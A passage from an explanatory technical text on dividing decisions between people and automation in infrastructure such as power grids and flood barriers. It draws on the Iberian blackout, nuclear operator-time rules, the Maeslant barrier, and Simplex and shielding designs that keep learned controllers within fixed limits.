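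### How much time the operators had

Whether an operator has time to intervene depends on when they start. A later paper, *The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026), assumes that a reactor switched by hand takes 30 seconds to act. If an operator had started switching it on at the first large disconnection, the reactor would have come on at 12:33:27, three seconds after the collapse. An operator who started at 12:32:00 could have had it working by 12:32:30, well before the Granada transformer disconnected.

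But the operator would have seen no reason to hurry at 12:32:00. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, which is within the normal European range. The relay was measuring the other side, where the voltage was too high. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the power stations supplied. Better measurements would have made the first sign detectable earlier, giving operators more time. The expert panel concluded that, with the measurements operators had, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

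If the time is counted from the morning, the operators had hours to decide. At about 10:30 the voltage in part of the grid briefly approached 435 kilovolts, the Spanish limit. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, reports that grid operators elsewhere typically respond to such stress by starting extra power stations that can control voltage, often hydroelectric ones. The Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review. Both own power stations, so they have an interest in the grid operator being found at fault.

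EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. Software that checks whether a grid could survive the next failure typically refreshes its results every five to fifteen minutes. Operators may therefore have time to make several quick changes but not to learn what the last one did, and may be relying on an outdated analysis. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had, but the risk applies to any control room.

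The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said its reactors worked correctly but could not make up for power stations that failed to control voltage as the rules required. The expert panel partly supports this view. It found that in the last 38 seconds only equipment that adjusts continuously to the voltage, such as generators in the right control mode, could have limited the rise.

The panel nevertheless recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, according to Power Magazine. Enlit World describes a more cautious recommendation to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. EPRI reports that France has automated about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Automatic reactors might well have helped Spain during the 57 seconds before the Granada disconnection.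 But by 12:33:17, when plants were disconnecting within a second of each other, switching in a few large reactors would probably have been too little.

### How fast the automation has to be

A machine that replaces the operator may still be too slow. An overvoltage relay usually has a set delay before it disconnects a plant, and it cancels the disconnection if the voltage falls far enough during that time. Any corrective action therefore has to take effect before the delay ends. Alalem Albustami and colleagues compared relay delays of up to one second with the response times of different controls. The fastest electronic devices respond in 20 milliseconds, and a plant takes about 100 milliseconds to change its own reactive power.

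One study simulated 108 disturbances that could set off relays on four model grids. Without corrective action, the relays disconnected plants 1,363 times. With the corrective actions calculated by the study's method, no plant disconnected during the two seconds simulated, whether the relays waited 0.16 seconds or one second. When the relays waited 20 milliseconds or less, some plants could be kept connected only by measures taken before the disturbance.

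The delay also affected how much equipment a grid would need. On the smallest model grid, with relays that waited 50 milliseconds, 300 megavars of the fastest devices still left one plant unprotected in one disturbance. With a delay of 160 milliseconds, 48 megavars from the plants themselves protected every plant. The simulations assume relays that cancel as soon as the voltage drops back to their setting. Many real relays cancel only after the voltage drops further, and the researchers found that requiring a further drop of 2% can change the necessary reserve as much as the delay does.

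The time available therefore depends partly on how people choose to set the relays that disconnect plants. Some Spanish plants disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief peak pass, and others had relays set to trip below the voltage the plants were supposed to withstand. Owners may resist a longer delay because it exposes their equipment to high voltage for longer, while everyone on the grid shares the benefit of the extra tenth of a second.

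### Why load shedding did not help

Load shedding ran between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, and the panel confirmed that it worked as designed. Its designers had planned for a simple shortage of generation, but in Spain the frequency fell because high voltage was disconnecting the generators. Disconnecting customers could not fix that and may have made it worse, because the voltage rises further when lines are more lightly loaded and customers' equipment stops absorbing reactive power. EPRI warns that load shedding can speed up a collapse in a grid that already has problems with high voltage.

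The relays responded to the falling frequency and were not designed to check the voltage first. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage. The engineers who set up the scheme had no earlier case of this kind to test it against.

Other automatic functions worked better. The relays on the lines to France separated Spain and Portugal promptly, and people in most of Europe noticed nothing, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* points out. This happened in the same three seconds as the useless load shedding. The difference is that a grid that loses step with its neighbour should separate whatever the cause, but the right response to a falling frequency depends on why it is falling.

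Manual control was therefore too slow, and the designers of the fixed automation had not planned for this failure. Requiring an operator to approve the load shedding would have solved neither problem, because the operator would have had about five seconds. The panel recommended updating these defence plans so that they also respond to fast changes in voltage.

### The nuclear industry's thirty minutes

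Nuclear regulators require designers to give operators time to decide. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to stay safe without any operator action for about 30 minutes after an accident begins. Safety systems must start automatically and have enough capacity, such as cooling water, to last that long. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) sets out how inspectors should check this.

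The designer measures time from the first indication in the control room that a safety system is needed, and estimates how long the operators will take to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. In the safety analysis, the designer can assume manual action only after that estimated time or after 30 minutes, whichever is later. The operators must then finish their actions before the last moment at which the safety system can still start in time.

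Suppose operators would be ready after 12 minutes and need 6 more to carry out the action. The analysis assumes they begin at minute 30 and finish at minute 36. The design passes if the safety system must start by minute 45, but fails if it must start by minute 33, even though the operators would probably have finished at minute 18. If the design fails, the designer has to automate the action or enlarge the equipment to allow more time.

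The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, before they understand what has happened. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. During those 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early, but they must not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

Other authorities apply the idea differently:

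- Western European regulators start the 30 minutes at the event that causes the accident, not at its first indication in the control room. They also allow earlier action if the designer justifies it and operators regularly practise it in a simulator.
- The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* offers 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site as examples, which each designer has to justify. ONR has no fixed 60-minute figure.
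- In the United States, American Nuclear Society's *ANS 58.8* (1994) set different minimum diagnosis times for different plant conditions. Its current replacement, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for calculating and validating the time for each action.

ONR accepts exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm can stop the crane in far less than 30 minutes because the driver is already at the controls, the signal is clear and the right action is always the same, none of which is true for a grid operator in a storm.

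Infrastructure operators could adopt the method more easily than the 30-minute figure. A reactor designer can gain half an hour with a bigger tank, but no affordable reserve would keep a national grid running through every failure for that long. A utility can still write down, for each emergency action, when the available time starts, when the operator can be ready and when it is too late. The 30-minute expectation covers only the accidents that designers have planned for. For severe accidents beyond those, ONR advises inspectors to treat with considerable caution any claim that operators will act early, because operators will have practised for such events only in exercises and limited simulators.

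### When to automate

If a person cannot act in time, the choice is between automation and accepting the harm. Often, though, a person could act and the delay would merely cost something. An engineer can then compare the expected costs. Let p be the chance that the software chooses wrongly and q the chance that the person does. Let C be the cost of a wrong action and D the damage done by waiting for the person. Letting the software act costs p·C on average, and waiting costs q·C + D. Automation is the better choice when

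(p − q)·C < D.

Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time and the person 1%, and a wrong action does 100 units of damage. Leaving the decision to the person then prevents (0.05 − 0.01) × 100 = 4 units of damage on average, so automation is the better choice once waiting does more than 4 units. If waiting adds half a unit of damage per minute, the person has eight minutes to decide.

Earthquake braking clearly favors automation. A needless stop delays passengers, so C is small, while people may die during the wait for a human decision. Closing a flood barrier by mistake blocks ships and can trap river water behind it, so C is larger, and the hours of warning keep D small. The Dutch nevertheless gave a computer the decision to close the storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam, because they expected people to make more mistakes. If p is smaller than q, the left side is negative and automation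 is the better choice even when waiting does no harm.

The rule treats all wrong actions alike. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's archive, separates missed failures from false alarms and accounts for how common real failures are, which matters when they are rare. If 10 of 1,000 suspicious readings come from real failures and the software raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest, it will act needlessly about 50 times and usefully at most 10 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless action does, including how many people it affects and how easily someone can reverse it.

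Engineers know less about p than about the other numbers, especially in a disaster. Ordinary faults happen every week, so a utility soon learns how often its software handles them correctly. A disaster may be the first of its kind, and engineers can test beforehand only for the failures they have thought of. The grid also changes, so records from before millions of households installed solar panels are little help in predicting how today's grid behaves when the voltage rises.

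An average error rate can hide the problem. Suppose software handles 1,000 disturbances. In 990 familiar ones, both the software and an operator are wrong 1% of the time. In the 10 unfamiliar ones, the software is wrong 60% of the time and the operator 20%. Overall, the software is wrong 1.6% of the time and the operator 1.2%, so with C at 100 the rule is to automate once the harm from waiting exceeds 0.4. For the unfamiliar disturbances alone, the threshold is (0.6 − 0.2) × 100 = 40. An engineer who uses the average would automate decisions that a person should make, and the software may be unable to detect that a disturbance is unfamiliar.

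The operator's error rate is just as uncertain in such events, since nobody has practised for them either. An engineer can avoid guessing both numbers by asking how much more often than the operator the software could be wrong before waiting became the better choice. The answer is D ÷ C. If waiting causes a loss of 30 and a wrong action a loss of 100, the software can be wrong up to 30 percentage points more often. If the two losses are equal, waiting is never the better choice, however unreliable the software is, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

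On the day of the blackout, the result of this test would have depended on the time. At 12:33:19 the grid was about to collapse anyway, so letting an imperfect automatic scheme try would have risked little. The operators had eleven minutes between the two episodes of swings. Waiting for a fresh analysis before the next switching action would probably have done little harm, and the analysis might have shown them how much their own measures were raising the voltage.

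## Choosing who decides each kind of change

To compare the expected costs of automation and waiting, an engineer needs a value for C, the cost of a wrong action. C can differ ten-thousandfold between two changes that the same program makes, so the engineer has to sort the changes, mainly by four properties, before deciding who should make them.

The first two are reach and reversibility, which combine into a rough estimate:

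harm from a wrong change = people affected × minutes until someone reverses it + harm that nobody can reverse.

If software tilts an antenna the wrong way, 200 callers may lose their connection for five minutes, a loss of 1,000 user-minutes. If it connects a feeder with 3,000 customers to a line that cannot carry them, and power returns after ten minutes, the loss is 30,000 customer-minutes. If a new switching rule makes this mistake on 400 feeders at once, the loss is 12 million customer-minutes. Installing the rule on one feeder first would cut that loss by a factor of 400, so the number of people a mistake affects depends partly on how engineers introduce the change.

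The last term in the estimate is easy to overlook because people can often reverse a setting but not its effects. An operator can close a floodgate again, but this does not undo the damage to houses that the water has already flooded.

The third property is the quality of the information. A meter can measure a grid's frequency precisely, but no sensor reliably shows whether someone is standing downstream of a gate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sorts actions in software security by five criteria, two of which refine this property: whether anyone can verify the result and whether an attacker could have interfered.

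Finally, some changes make one group safer by putting another in danger. Software can calculate that a flood would reach 300 people on one bank or 5,000 on the other, but that doesn't settle whether the 300 should be flooded. People have to make that choice, either during the disaster or in rules they write beforehand, and the law limits whom they may cut off.

The table applies these properties to eight changes. The assignments are judgements, and a utility with better sensors or slower operators could reasonably choose differently.

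| Change | Reach and reversibility | Information, and who loses | Human position and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a setting, such as an antenna's tilt | A few hundred phones; reversible in minutes | Signal strength is easy to measure; some callers near the mast may lose reception | Out of the loop, within a fixed range, because mistakes are small and soon visible |
| Rerouting data around a cut cable | One link's traffic; reversible in seconds | Good for the broken link, poorer for congestion further away | Out of the loop for the local repair; on the loop for large shifts between regions, which can overload other links |
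| Restoring a feeder | A few thousand customers; power can go off again, but an electrocution is permanent | Good on loads, poor on where crews are working | On the loop if the plan causes no overload and a block at the switch protects crews; otherwise in the loop |
| Shedding load | Up to a whole city; power returns, but some harm to patients at home is permanent | Frequency is easy to measure, medical need is not; some lose power so that others keep it | Out of the loop in an emergency lasting seconds, using a list people drew up; in the loop for cuts planned hours ahead |
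| Opening a floodgate into farmland | A valley; nobody can recall the water | Forecasts are uncertain; one group floods so that another stays dry | In the loop, because the harm is permanent and falls on people who gain nothing |
| Moving a drone that provides phone coverage | Hundreds of people; the drone can return in minutes | Phones out of range are invisible to it; their owners lose their signal | On the loop, because mistakes are brief and an operator may know who stayed behind |
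| Changing a control rule | Every site that uses it; the rule is reversible, the damage may not be | Effects may appear only in the next disturbance | In the loop, with tests and a trial at one site, because a mistake would repeat everywhere |
| Retraining a model | Everywhere the model runs; reversible if engineers keep the old version | Nobody can read off what has changed; accuracy may fall in some districts | In the loop and never during a disaster, because finding new weaknesses takes time |

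### Levels of automation

The four human positions leave out a lot of detail. Engineers have a finer scale, which Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea equipment. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer

1. offers no help;
2. offers all the options;
3. narrows them to a few;
4. recommends one;
5. carries out its recommendation if the person approves;
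6. gives the person a limited time to veto it, then acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. informs the person only if asked;
9. informs the person only if the program selects the event for reporting;
10. decides and acts without regard to the person.

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop to level 6, or to level 7 if the person can still reverse the action. The step from 5 to 6 matters most in a disaster because at level 6 the system acts even if nobody answers, instead of waiting for approval.

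The 2000 model applies the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A utility that restores feeders with operator approval has almost fully automated gathering, analysis and switching, but its decisions are at level 5. In a utility with hand-operated switches, software may choose the plan and a crew carry it out, so the decision is more automated than the action. Rating the functions separately also helps locate a weakness. Before the Iberian blackout, automating reactive power measurement and reactor switching would have given operators more time without taking any decision away from them.

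After choosing a provisional level of automation for each function, the designer checks how it affects the operator's workload, understanding and skills. The designer then checks how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. Parasuraman and colleagues favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information when the automation is reliable, but were more cautious about automating decisions where a mistake would be serious.

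Critics object that the scale misleads designers. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when the design problem is how people and computers work together, and that one mission may need many different mixtures of human and computer control. A level also doesn't show how people work. Two control rooms can both operate at level 5 even if operators in one spend five minutes studying each plan and those in the other click through a hundred an hour.

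Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, has defended the levels, arguing that designers must decide how much of each function to automate, whatever they call the result. Part of the criticism also doesn't apply to the 2000 model, which doesn't use a single level for a whole system. The scale is a good way to record who has to act before something happens, but it can't show whether that person has the time and information to do it well.

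### Thousands of approvals after a storm

Sharma and Pursiainen assign human roles by type of task. Software stabilises the grid within milliseconds with nobody in the loop, provided the design and its safeguards are safe. People supervise steady operation and predictive maintenance from on the loop. Restoring service and reconfiguring the system require a person's approval before each high-consequence action. People in command handle crisis management, because someone must answer politically and legally for the trade-offs. One system can switch between these arrangements.

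This scheme is hardest to apply to restoration. Suppose a hurricane damages 1,000 feeders and each needs two switching plans. At five minutes per plan, ten operators working without a break need almost 17 hours to approve all 2,000, and the average plan waits more than eight hours. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves warn of decision fatigue.

If ten operators spent only 30 seconds on each plan, they would finish in 100 minutes, but their approval would be close to a formality. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 plans contain a serious mistake, and operators catch 80% of mistakes in a five-minute review but only 10% in a 30-second one. With the shorter review, operators would stop four of the bad plans and approve the other 36.

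Suppose instead that automatic checks release 1,900 routine plans and send the 100 most unusual to the operators, who spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes. If 30 of the 40 mistakes are among those 100, the operators stop 24. This selective review stops more mistakes than the quick one whenever

share of mistakes sent to operators × 0.8 > 0.1,

so the checks have to pick out more than one mistake in eight. That is a low bar, but checks that rely on the same faulty map as the planner may miss it.

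Operators can have the same blind spot. Ghanem uses a formula from research on redundant software to show why two checks may be weaker than they look. If b is the chance of a mistake in a given situation and t the chance that the reviewer misses it, the share of cases in which a mistake gets through is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when reviewers tend to miss mistakes in the same situations that cause them. Suppose the map is accurate for half the feeders, where 0.5% of plans are wrong and operators miss 10% of the mistakes. For the other half, the map is outdated, 3.5% of plans are wrong, and operators, who use the same map, miss 90% of the mistakes. Multiplying the average rates, 2% and 50%, gives an estimate that 1% of plans are wrong and pass review. The true figure is 1.6%, or 32 of the 2,000 plans instead of 20. Ghanem adds that someone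 who reads the machine's assessment before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

He also proposes a measurement that control rooms could adopt. Engineers plant mistakes among the plans, then divide the rate at which operators miss the software's mistakes by the rate at which they miss the planted ones. If operators miss 60% of the software's mistakes and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and judging them by the planted mistakes alone would greatly overstate how much protection their approval adds.

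The case for bounded autonomy is strongest where a machine can test the result. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. Engineers can test a software repair on a copy of the program before installing it. A utility can also simulate a switching plan, but the simulation doesn't include damage from the last few minutes, such as a tree that has fallen on the backup line.

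"Restoration" is too broad a category for a single rule, because it includes both reconnecting 3,000 customers and restarting a national grid after a collapse. A restart involves fewer, larger steps, any of which could bring the grid down again, so it makes sense for people to approve each one. For ordinary feeders, people can approve a policy instead. Before the storm arrives, managers could authorise every plan that passes the checks during the next twelve hours, with hospitals first. That approval affects a whole region, so it deserves an hour of scrutiny, and managers can spend that long on it because there is only one to review.

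The same applies to crisis command. In a collapse as fast as the Iberian one, people can direct the response only through plans and limits they wrote beforehand.

### When the link to the operator fails

The designer has to decide in advance what the software does if a disaster cuts the link to the control room. A gate that diverts a river into farmland illustrates the three main options. Suppose the link fails when the river is 60 centimetres below the top of a town's dike and rising 10 centimetres an hour. The water will reach the top in six hours. The gate takes an hour to open and the river takes another hour to respond, so opening must start within four hours.

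**Freezing** leaves the gate as it is. The town is unharmed if the link returns within four hours, but otherwise it floods. Freezing is better suited to a switch on a power line where a repair crew may be working, because a longer outage is less harmful than electrocuting someone.

Software can follow orders that people agreed in advance, such as opening the gate when the water is 20 centimetres below the top, which happens after four hours. People can debate and test such an order in calm weather, but it may not fit the disaster that comes. For example, the storm that cut the link may also have cut off the telephones of the farmers who were supposed to leave.

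The Eastern Scheldt storm surge barrier in the Netherlands uses an order of this kind. A computer model advises on when to close the barrier, but people decide. If the water at the barrier actually reaches 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, all 62 gates close automatically, even if those people are unreachable, undecided or mistaken.

**Gaining authority after a time limit.** The software may decide for itself once the operator has been silent for long enough. If the limit is one hour, it could flood the farmland three hours before anyone needs to choose. With a limit of five hours, it acts too late. The designer should therefore count back from the end of the time available:

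latest handover = time available − time the action needs − safety margin.

With a margin of half an hour, authority passes to the software after 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 hours. If the river starts to rise faster, the handover must happen earlier.

*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes a small version of such a limit. Its demonstration program helps a user steer a vehicle, and its software components restart periodically to clear out errors and malicious code. Before the main component restarts, a countdown can let the user proceed at once or postpone the restart, but nobody can postpone restarts indefinitely. This is level 6 on the scale, and it relies on a user who can see the countdown. If the link is down, silence isn't evidence of consent, because the operator may have decided to keep the gate closed and sent an order that never arrived.

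Operators can reduce this problem by sending decisions ahead with an expiry time, such as "keep the gate closed until 18:00". But anyone who wants the gate open can then start by cutting the link, so that operators can't renew the order. When the order expires, the software should therefore gain less authority than the operator had. It might open the gate only partway, and only if two local gauges both show high water.

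Which of the three to use depends on how the change was sorted. Time limits suit a drone that has lost its operator, because a bad move affects few people and the drone can fly back. When a change is permanent and moves danger from one group to another, people should write the order beforehand, and the gate should stay frozen until the order's conditions are met.

### The Maeslant barrier

At the Maeslant barrier, engineers gave a computer a decision that people had time to make. The barrier protects about 2 million people and can close the shipping channel to Rotterdam with two floating gates, each 210 metres long. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure* (Waasdorp, 2025) describes how the computer, called BOS, makes the decision. BOS combines weather forecasts, water levels and the state of the equipment, and starts a closure when the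 predicted water levels reach 3 metres above the reference level in Rotterdam and 2.9 metres in Dordrecht. If the Rhine is carrying more than 6,000 cubic metres per second, BOS times the closure for the turn of the tide so that the river doesn't endanger the dikes inland.

A second program then operates the pumps, valves and dock doors that move the gates into place (Beers, Booy and colleagues, *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, 2025). *Software Engineering with Formal Methods* (2008), a paper on the development of BOS, describes BOS's decisions as completely autonomous.

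*Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) traces the removal of people to the original requirement that the barrier fail to close no more than once in 1,000 requests. The contractor concluded that the whole procedure had to be automatic to avoid human error. CGI, which built BOS, gives the same reason but says the ministry made the decision. It also says that people fail once in every 1,000 decisions. If that were right, a single human decision per closure would account for all the permitted failures, leaving no margin for a broken pump or a power cut.

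No single rate can be right for every decision, although CGI calls this one scientifically proven. An official with hours of warning and colleagues to consult is in a different position from someone alone on a night shift. CGI also had a product to sell. The argument for automation depends on comparing this human rate with the computer's, and the estimates for the barrier turned out to be far too optimistic.

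| Requirement or estimate | Chance of failing to close, per request |
|---|---|
| Original design requirement | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reassessment in 2003 | About 1 in 10 |
| Relaxed requirement | 1 in 100 |
| Recent fault tree, without human repairs | 7 in 100 |
| Baseline that includes human repairs | 1 in 100 |

Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the hundredfold gap between the first two rows. The designers made one estimate for all the software, while the reassessment used a separate estimate for each task, and even the lowest of these exceeded the designers' total. The designers also assumed a strict safety organisation that Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, had not set up. Rijkswaterstaat judged 1 in 1,000 unachievable. It adopted 1 in 100 after a study found that this would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes.

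To meet it, Rijkswaterstaat brought people back, formally giving staff the task of repairing or working around failures during a closure. It also introduced risk-based maintenance. The last two rows of the table show how much now depends on those repairs. Waasdorp reports that the fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, gives a 7% chance of failure before analysts add the human interventions. To reach the 1% baseline, staff have to prevent about six of every seven failures. The software that controls the dock doors is the largest single contributor in the fault tree, although the method behind that estimate is outdated.

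In Waasdorp's calculations, the chance of failure is 0.4% with well-trained operators, 9% with untrained ones and 7% with no human help. By these figures, untrained staff could do more harm than good, but the calculation is simple and its error rates come from a handbook, not from observing the barrier's staff. One expert Waasdorp consulted thought that human decisions could make closure more reliable, contrary to the premise of the original design.

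*Maeslant Barrier* (Walraven, 2019), a Rijkswaterstaat presentation, lists training, exercises and exams for the staff, who can also operate the barrier by hand. At one closure, teams of water experts, technicians and decision-makers stayed at the barrier throughout. Automation did not remove human error from maintenance. Walraven gives the example of bolts that someone had overtightened, and Waasdorp mentions a pump that nobody tested after servicing it, so the fault appeared only when the pump was needed.

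People can also start a closure, which gives the barrier two chances to close. Until December 2023, every closure was either a test or the result of the manager's intervention, according to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*. If the computer and the staff each missed one necessary closure in 100, independently of each other, both would miss only one in 10,000. In practice they rely on many of the same forecasts, so the covariance in Ghanem's formula applies here too.

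Two chances to close also mean more needless closures, but a needless closure does much less harm than a missed one. The annual test in September 2026 stopped shipping for more than 15 hours, according to WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*. Mooyaart calculates that failure to close accounts for more than 70% of the estimated flood frequency in Rotterdam. This difference in harm is a better reason for automatic closure than CGI's error rate. That reason does not apply to the gate into farmland, because a needless opening would flood people who would have stayed dry.

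Experience gives little evidence of the true failure rate. The storm of 21 December 2023 caused the first automatic closure at the normal threshold since the barrier opened in 1997, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Stormvloedrapport 101*. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 would take about 300 closures without a failure, or three centuries at one test a year. The agency's reliability experts consider the current analysis too poor to validate, Mooyaart reports. In October 2026 Rijkswaterstaat rated the condition of the country's storm surge barriers as mediocre for the first time, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), which attributes the problem to overdue maintenance.

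## Setting limits the software cannot change

People who let software act without approving each change must decide beforehand what it may never do. They set operating limits, which define the configurations and rates of change the software may use and which the software cannot alter. Within these limits it can adapt freely, even by choosing a configuration nobody foresaw. For example, an electricity network with 20 switches has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible switch settings. Engineers can't examine them all in advance, but they can write a few rules that every permitted setting must satisfy.

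### What to limit

On a local electricity network, the rules the software cannot change might require that no line carries more than its rated current, each section has only one source of supply, and no switch closes while a repair crew's safety tag is on it.

A cap on how much a program may change per minute limits the damage when it repeats one mistake everywhere. Suppose a faulty program starts to disconnect 400 feeders that serve 3,000 customers each. If it may switch no more than four feeders a minute and an operator stops it after five minutes, 60,000 customers lose power instead of 1.2 million. Amazon announced caps of this kind after its outage of October 2025. But the same cap slows recovery, so restoring 400 feeders after a hurricane would take 100 minutes. A cap also has to limit the total change over a longer period, because ten commands that each disconnect 5% of a city's customers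 would cut power to half of them.

Managers can also name a minimum service that the software must never withdraw, such as power for a hospital and a waterworks, or emergency calls on a damaged telephone network. A disaster can make such a rule impossible to obey. If the hospital and the waterworks need 1.2 megawatts and the surviving generators produce 1.0, every configuration breaks the rule, and software that cannot break it will do nothing. People therefore need to agree beforehand on the order in which the software may reduce these services. For example, the waterworks might run at reduced power for some hours while the town uses the water stored in its tower.

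Limits only work if the software cannot edit them. A maximum stored in a settings file that the program rewrites as it adapts is just a starting value. Engineers should put the limits in a runtime monitor, a separate component that must check every command before it reaches the equipment. They also have to prevent indirect changes. If the software can update the line ratings in the shared network model, a command that overloads a line can pass the monitor even though the monitor's rules haven't changed.

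### The Simplex architecture

A monitor that only refuses bad actions leaves open what should happen instead. In the Simplex architecture, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain in detail, a simpler controller takes over. The advanced controller normally runs the system and may be a neural network or other software too complex to verify. The fallback controller is simple and well tested. A decision module switches between them by repeating a short cycle:

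1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts what state the action would lead to by the next check.
3. If the system would stay within its limits until then, and the fallback controller could still keep it there afterwards, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over before the action happens.
5. The fallback controller keeps control until the system meets a condition for handing it back.

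The third step requires more than staying within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Better brakes would enlarge the car's recoverable set, because the set depends on the fallback as well as the limits.

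Take a flood basin in which the water may not rise above 5 metres. With the inlet fully open, the water rises by 2 centimetres a minute. The fallback controller can only close the inlet, which takes 10 minutes. The inflow falls steadily to zero during that time, and the water rises by another 10 centimetres. In general, a state is recoverable if

level + r² ÷ (2c) ≤ limit,

where r is the current rate of rise and c is how quickly the fallback can reduce that rate, here by 0.2 centimetres per minute every minute. The formula for a car's braking distance has the same form. With the inlet fully open, the recoverable levels end at 4.90 metres. If the decision module checks once a minute, the water can rise 2 centimetres between checks, so the module has to hand over as soon as it finds the water above 4.88 metres. If it waited for the limit itself, the water would reach 5.10 metres.

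*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, by multiplying the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks. A cap on the rate of change therefore lets the software work closer to the limit. If the software may open the inlet only halfway, the whole margin in the basin shrinks from 12 centimetres to 3.5.

The cycle guarantees safety because the system starts in a recoverable state and the decision module accepts only actions that lead to another one. By definition, the fallback controller can keep the system safe from any recoverable state, so it can take over whenever the module rejects an action. Engineers do not need to prove anything about the advanced controller. They can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety analysis, which is a large advantage when software keeps changing. But *Restart-Based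 Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system is safe only if the fallback controller and the decision module run correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all three run on one computer, a crash or a flooded cabinet can disable them together.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested the design in a power-system simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar installation, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The target was 480 volts and the upper limit was 494.4. To test the switch, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the decision module switched to the fallback at 492.1 volts on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.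 The neural network was faster than the fallback, bringing the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds rather than 102. It also held the voltage when the researchers disconnected the microgrid's diesel generator and battery, a test closer to disaster conditions.

If the advanced controller regains control as soon as the system is recoverable, it may repeat the action that caused the switch to the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a minimum time under the fallback because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which a person returns control after assessing the problem. That is the better choice in a disaster if the fallback can keep working long enough, since whatever caused the advanced controller's error is probably still present.

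A fallback controller also meets official advice to keep a way of running industrial equipment without AI. It is hard to build for infrastructure because it cannot simply shut the system down. A grid's fallback may have to run for hours or days with whatever equipment survives, and each further failure shrinks the recoverable set. In the Iberian blackout, load shedding was in effect the fallback, but the grid had left the recoverable set by the time shedding started.

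Engineers may be unable to prove in advance that a fallback works from every state of a damaged network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In designs of this kind, the fallback keeps proposing complete recovery plans, and a monitor tests each one. If the fallback does not produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. Each new plan can account for the latest damage, provided that the damage has been reported.

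### Shields for learned controllers

A shield corrects individual actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets it choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. If a controller proposes three switching actions and only the last is dangerous, the second kind of shield replaces that one and the controller carries on. Simplex would instead put the fallback in charge until the conditions for returning control were met.

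A shield also has to plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. The shield must therefore keep the system in states from which at least one sequence of actions is safe. Any safe sequence counts, not just the one the fallback would carry out, so a shield can permit more than Simplex does. If the flood basin had an outlet that the fallback controller did not use, a shield could let the water rise closer to the limit. But somebody has to calculate which sequences are safe, using a simplified model of how the surroundings behave.

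Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tried a shield that looked only one step ahead. After a line failure, a learned controller kept a small simulated grid running for 50 of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. The controller lasted all 200 steps only after a redesign made it choose among preset actions. On a larger grid, the controller survived every step even without a shield, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a shield would help elsewhere.

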